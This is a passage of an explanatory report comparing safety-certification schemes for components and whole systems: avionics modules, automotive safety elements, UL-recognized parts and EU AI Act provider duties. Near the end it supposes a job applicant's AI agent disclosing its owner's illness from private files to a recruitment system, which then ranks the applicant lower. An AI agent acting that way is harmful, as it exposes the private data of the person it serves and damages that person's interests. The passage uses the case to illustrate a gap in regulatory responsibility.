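1. The company shows that the shared computer meets its requirements, including those that keep programs from disturbing one another.
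2. It shows that each program meets its requirements on that computer.
3. It tests the programs together on the computer, away from the aircraft.
4. It installs the system and shows that it works with the rest of the aircraft.

Each accepted module or program has a usage domain, a written description of the conditions under which the evidence holds. The FAA can record acceptance of a component in a letter, and its guidance covers reuse of the component in later projects. Suppose a manufacturer uses one computer with ten programs in three types of aircraft. Without reuse, it would need 33 sets of evidence for these 11 parts. With full reuse, it would need 11 sets, but it would still have to complete the third and fourth steps for each type of aircraft.

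EASA, the European regulator, recognises the same guidance in *AMC 20-170* (2018) and gives credit for certification in steps. *AMC 20-170* notes that companies don't integrate and verify the whole set of programs at once, the way they would for a function with its own computer. EASA therefore lets separate evidence replace some testing of the whole, which it can do because the first step has already shown that the computer keeps the programs apart.

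That condition is harder to meet on newer hardware. Matthews and VanderLeest (2021) point out in *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* that DO-297 predates the use of multicore processors in aircraft. The cores often share memory, so a program might take 6 milliseconds when the other cores are idle and 9 when they are busy. It would then miss an 8-millisecond deadline even though nobody had changed the program. The company therefore has to limit how much the cores can slow one another before it can rely on any timing measured separately.

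### Car parts designed for an unknown car

A chip supplier may design a steering controller before any carmaker has ordered it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows this and calls the part a safety element out of context. According to the testing company Intertek (2026), the supplier has no complete definition of the vehicle system, so it makes justified assumptions. It derives the part's safety requirements from those assumptions and bases its design, analysis and validation on them.

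The supplier states the assumptions in a safety manual, which the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, defines as a description of constraints and required activities for whoever integrates the part. The integrator must check each assumption against the actual car. Suppose the supplier assumed that the steering could tolerate a wrong command for 50 milliseconds and designed the controller to shut down within 40. If the carmaker's hazard analysis allows only 20, the assumption is false, and the carmaker can't use the supplier's safety case as it stands. The carmaker can add a faster monitor, change the steering so that it tolerates the delay, or ask the supplier to redesign the part.

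ZVEI also describes software that performs no safety function but has been shown not to interfere with software that does. A certificate of non-interference covers less than one for a working safety function, but it is often enough. For example, a music program doesn't need to be reliable if it can't overwrite the braking program's memory or take its processor time.

### Electrical components and their conditions

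UL, an American company that tests and certifies products, has separate programmes for finished goods and components. A listed product, such as a kettle, is ready for sale. According to UL (2014), a recognized component is incomplete in some construction features or restricted in performance. It is meant only for factory installation by a manufacturer that knows its limitations, and it may not carry the mark for listed products.

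Each recognized component comes with conditions of acceptability, which describe how a manufacturer may use it. For example, a power supply tested in air at up to 40°C might be recognized on the condition that the finished product keeps the air around it below that temperature. If a manufacturer seals it inside a cabinet that reaches 55°C, the recognition does not cover that use, and UL (2014) requires further evaluation. UL can confirm that a manufacturer has met the conditions only once the component is inside the end product.

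The manufacturer gets a shorter route to certifying the product because UL doesn't need to test the component from the beginning. But manufacturers have to read the conditions, and In Compliance Magazine's *Recognized Components and Ethical Compliance Obligations* reports that product designers often overlook them.

### What the schemes have in common

| Scheme | What the evidence for the part shows | Where its assumptions are | Who answers for the whole |
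|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Standard Order | The article meets a minimum performance standard | Installation instructions and limitations | The applicant for approval of the aircraft or the modification |
| DO-297 | The module or program meets specified requirements | Usage domain | The same applicant |
| ISO 26262 | The element meets requirements based on assumptions | Safety manual | The carmaker or other integrator |
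| UL recognition | The component meets UL's standards within stated limits | Conditions of acceptability | The manufacturer of the end product |

All four schemes let companies reuse evidence, require a record of the assumptions behind it, and leave the judgement on the whole system to a named party. None of them relies on safe parts always making a safe system. A certificate under these schemes is much like a contract, except that somebody also has to look for hazards that no contract covers.

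The arrangement is only as reliable as the integrator's check. A manufacturer can measure the air temperature around a power supply in minutes, but the shop has no similarly easy way to check the assumptions about the retrieved passages that its language model depends on.

### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for parts and wholes. It regulates general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, according to their capabilities, and AI systems according to the risks they pose (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

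Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, assigns responsibility for this work within the provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four are within the model's provider, so none includes responsibility for a customer's finished system.

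The duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, education and credit scoring, with some exceptions. The shop's refund system almost certainly fits neither description. But if a software company combined the same language model and retriever into a product that ranks job applicants, that product would be high-risk, and the company would have to manage its risks, test it before sale, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

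The company must then assess whether the complete system conforms to the Act. For recruitment systems, it does this itself, without an outside body. The assessment of the whole system is therefore separate from any assessment of its parts, but less independent than the FAA's approval of an aircraft.

### What suppliers of components owe the provider

*Article 25*, the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The maker of the language model might agree to disclose its test results and the model's known weaknesses, and to let the recruitment company run its own tests. The company can use all this as evidence, but the agreement does not transfer its responsibility for the system.

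Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. If the recruitment company downloads a free retriever, its developers have no obligation to the company, so the company has to find out for itself how the retriever fails.

Responsibility can also pass to whoever changes a system. If an employer buys the shop's customer-service software and adapts it to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the software high-risk, and the employer becomes its provider. Anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk also becomes its provider. Swapping the system's language model could count as a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't plan for the swap and the swap affects compliance.

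The original provider then has to cooperate with the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the 2026 amendment to the Act usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified that this cooperation includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also added fines for companies that break this duty or the duty to make a written agreement. But the original provider owes no cooperation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a small supplier that never expected its software to be used in recruitment, but it may leave the employer responsible for the whole system with very little evidence about its parts.

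A supplier may find it harder to rule out a use when its own system is being classified. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an exclusion in the terms of service would not count if the supplier's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was preparing separate ones on Article 25.

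### Which rules apply in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
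| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the law places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but the duties on those who assemble high-risk systems are still a year or more away. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, and further copies of those systems, will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly.

Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament, only one such standard for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

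### Machines and aircraft

European Union machinery law has long had a category for parts that are not yet machines, called "partly completed machinery" in the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation replaces an older directive in January 2027. A robot arm sold without a gripper or a task might qualify. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of the safety requirements that the arm meets. Whoever turns it into a working machine must assess the complete machine and sign a declaration for it. Several machines arranged and controlled to work as one also count as a single machine, so a production line built entirely from approved machines needs its own assessment.

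The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list that covers products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, stresses that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full.

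Similarly, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Aviation's technical standards are harder to adapt because conventional aircraft software has to trace back to written requirements, and engineers can't trace an individual neural network weight to a requirement. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on a standard for machine-learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Drafts covered models that finish learning before installation. In November 2025, EASA proposed its own detailed guidance on trustworthy AI.

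A frozen network could fit into DO-297's steps, but its usage domain would have to describe its inputs as well as the computer it runs on. The usage domain for TaxiNet, the taxiway network that did much worse on dark images, would have to include lighting conditions.

### Whether AI law assumes that safe parts make a safe whole

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the system's risks in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems, and its technical documentation must explain how the software components build on or feed into one another. A certificate for a model or a tool cannot replace this work, so the Act does not treat a high-risk system as safe just because its parts are. However, the Act does not explain how to do this work, and a provider that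 simply added up its suppliers' test results might do it badly.

The claim is more accurate for systems outside the high-risk group. The maker of the shop's language model may have to evaluate the model thoroughly and should, under the Code of Practice, consider what software others may build it into. But the AI Act doesn't require anyone to assess the shop's complete system for safety. The shop mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, though other laws, such as consumer law, still apply. Lawmakers may have judged that a wrongful refund does too little harm to justify an assessment, rather than believed that a safe model makes the whole system safe.

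Two US state laws leave the same gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose duties on developers of frontier models but no comparable duties on companies that only build products from those models.

The definition of a safety component also fits accidents caused by a component failure better than accidents in which the components work as intended. After the Omnibus, it covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. In the probable explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the touchdown sensors did what their designers expected. An AI module that adjusts a machine's speed to save energy might likewise work as specified and still cause an injury in combination with another module. A court could read "malfunctioning"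 broadly enough to include this. If it didn't, the module might fall outside the high-risk rules, although the machine's manufacturer would still have to consider the hazard.

The gap is widest where systems from different companies interact in use. Suppose a job applicant has a personal AI agent answer questions from a company's recruitment system. The system asks why the applicant spent time out of work, and the agent, which can read its owner's files, gives details of an illness. The recruitment system then ranks the applicant lower. Both systems' developers may have tested their products carefully, and the recruitment system's developer has to consider interactions with other systems, but no company is the provider of the combined system.

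The Commission's draft guidelines partly close this gap. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they extend to connected AI agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that they also address modular systems in which several components jointly influence a decision. This helps when one company connects the agents, because that company can act as the provider, just as whoever arranges several factory machines to work as one is responsible for the result. But nobody arranged for the applicant's agent and the recruitment system to interact.
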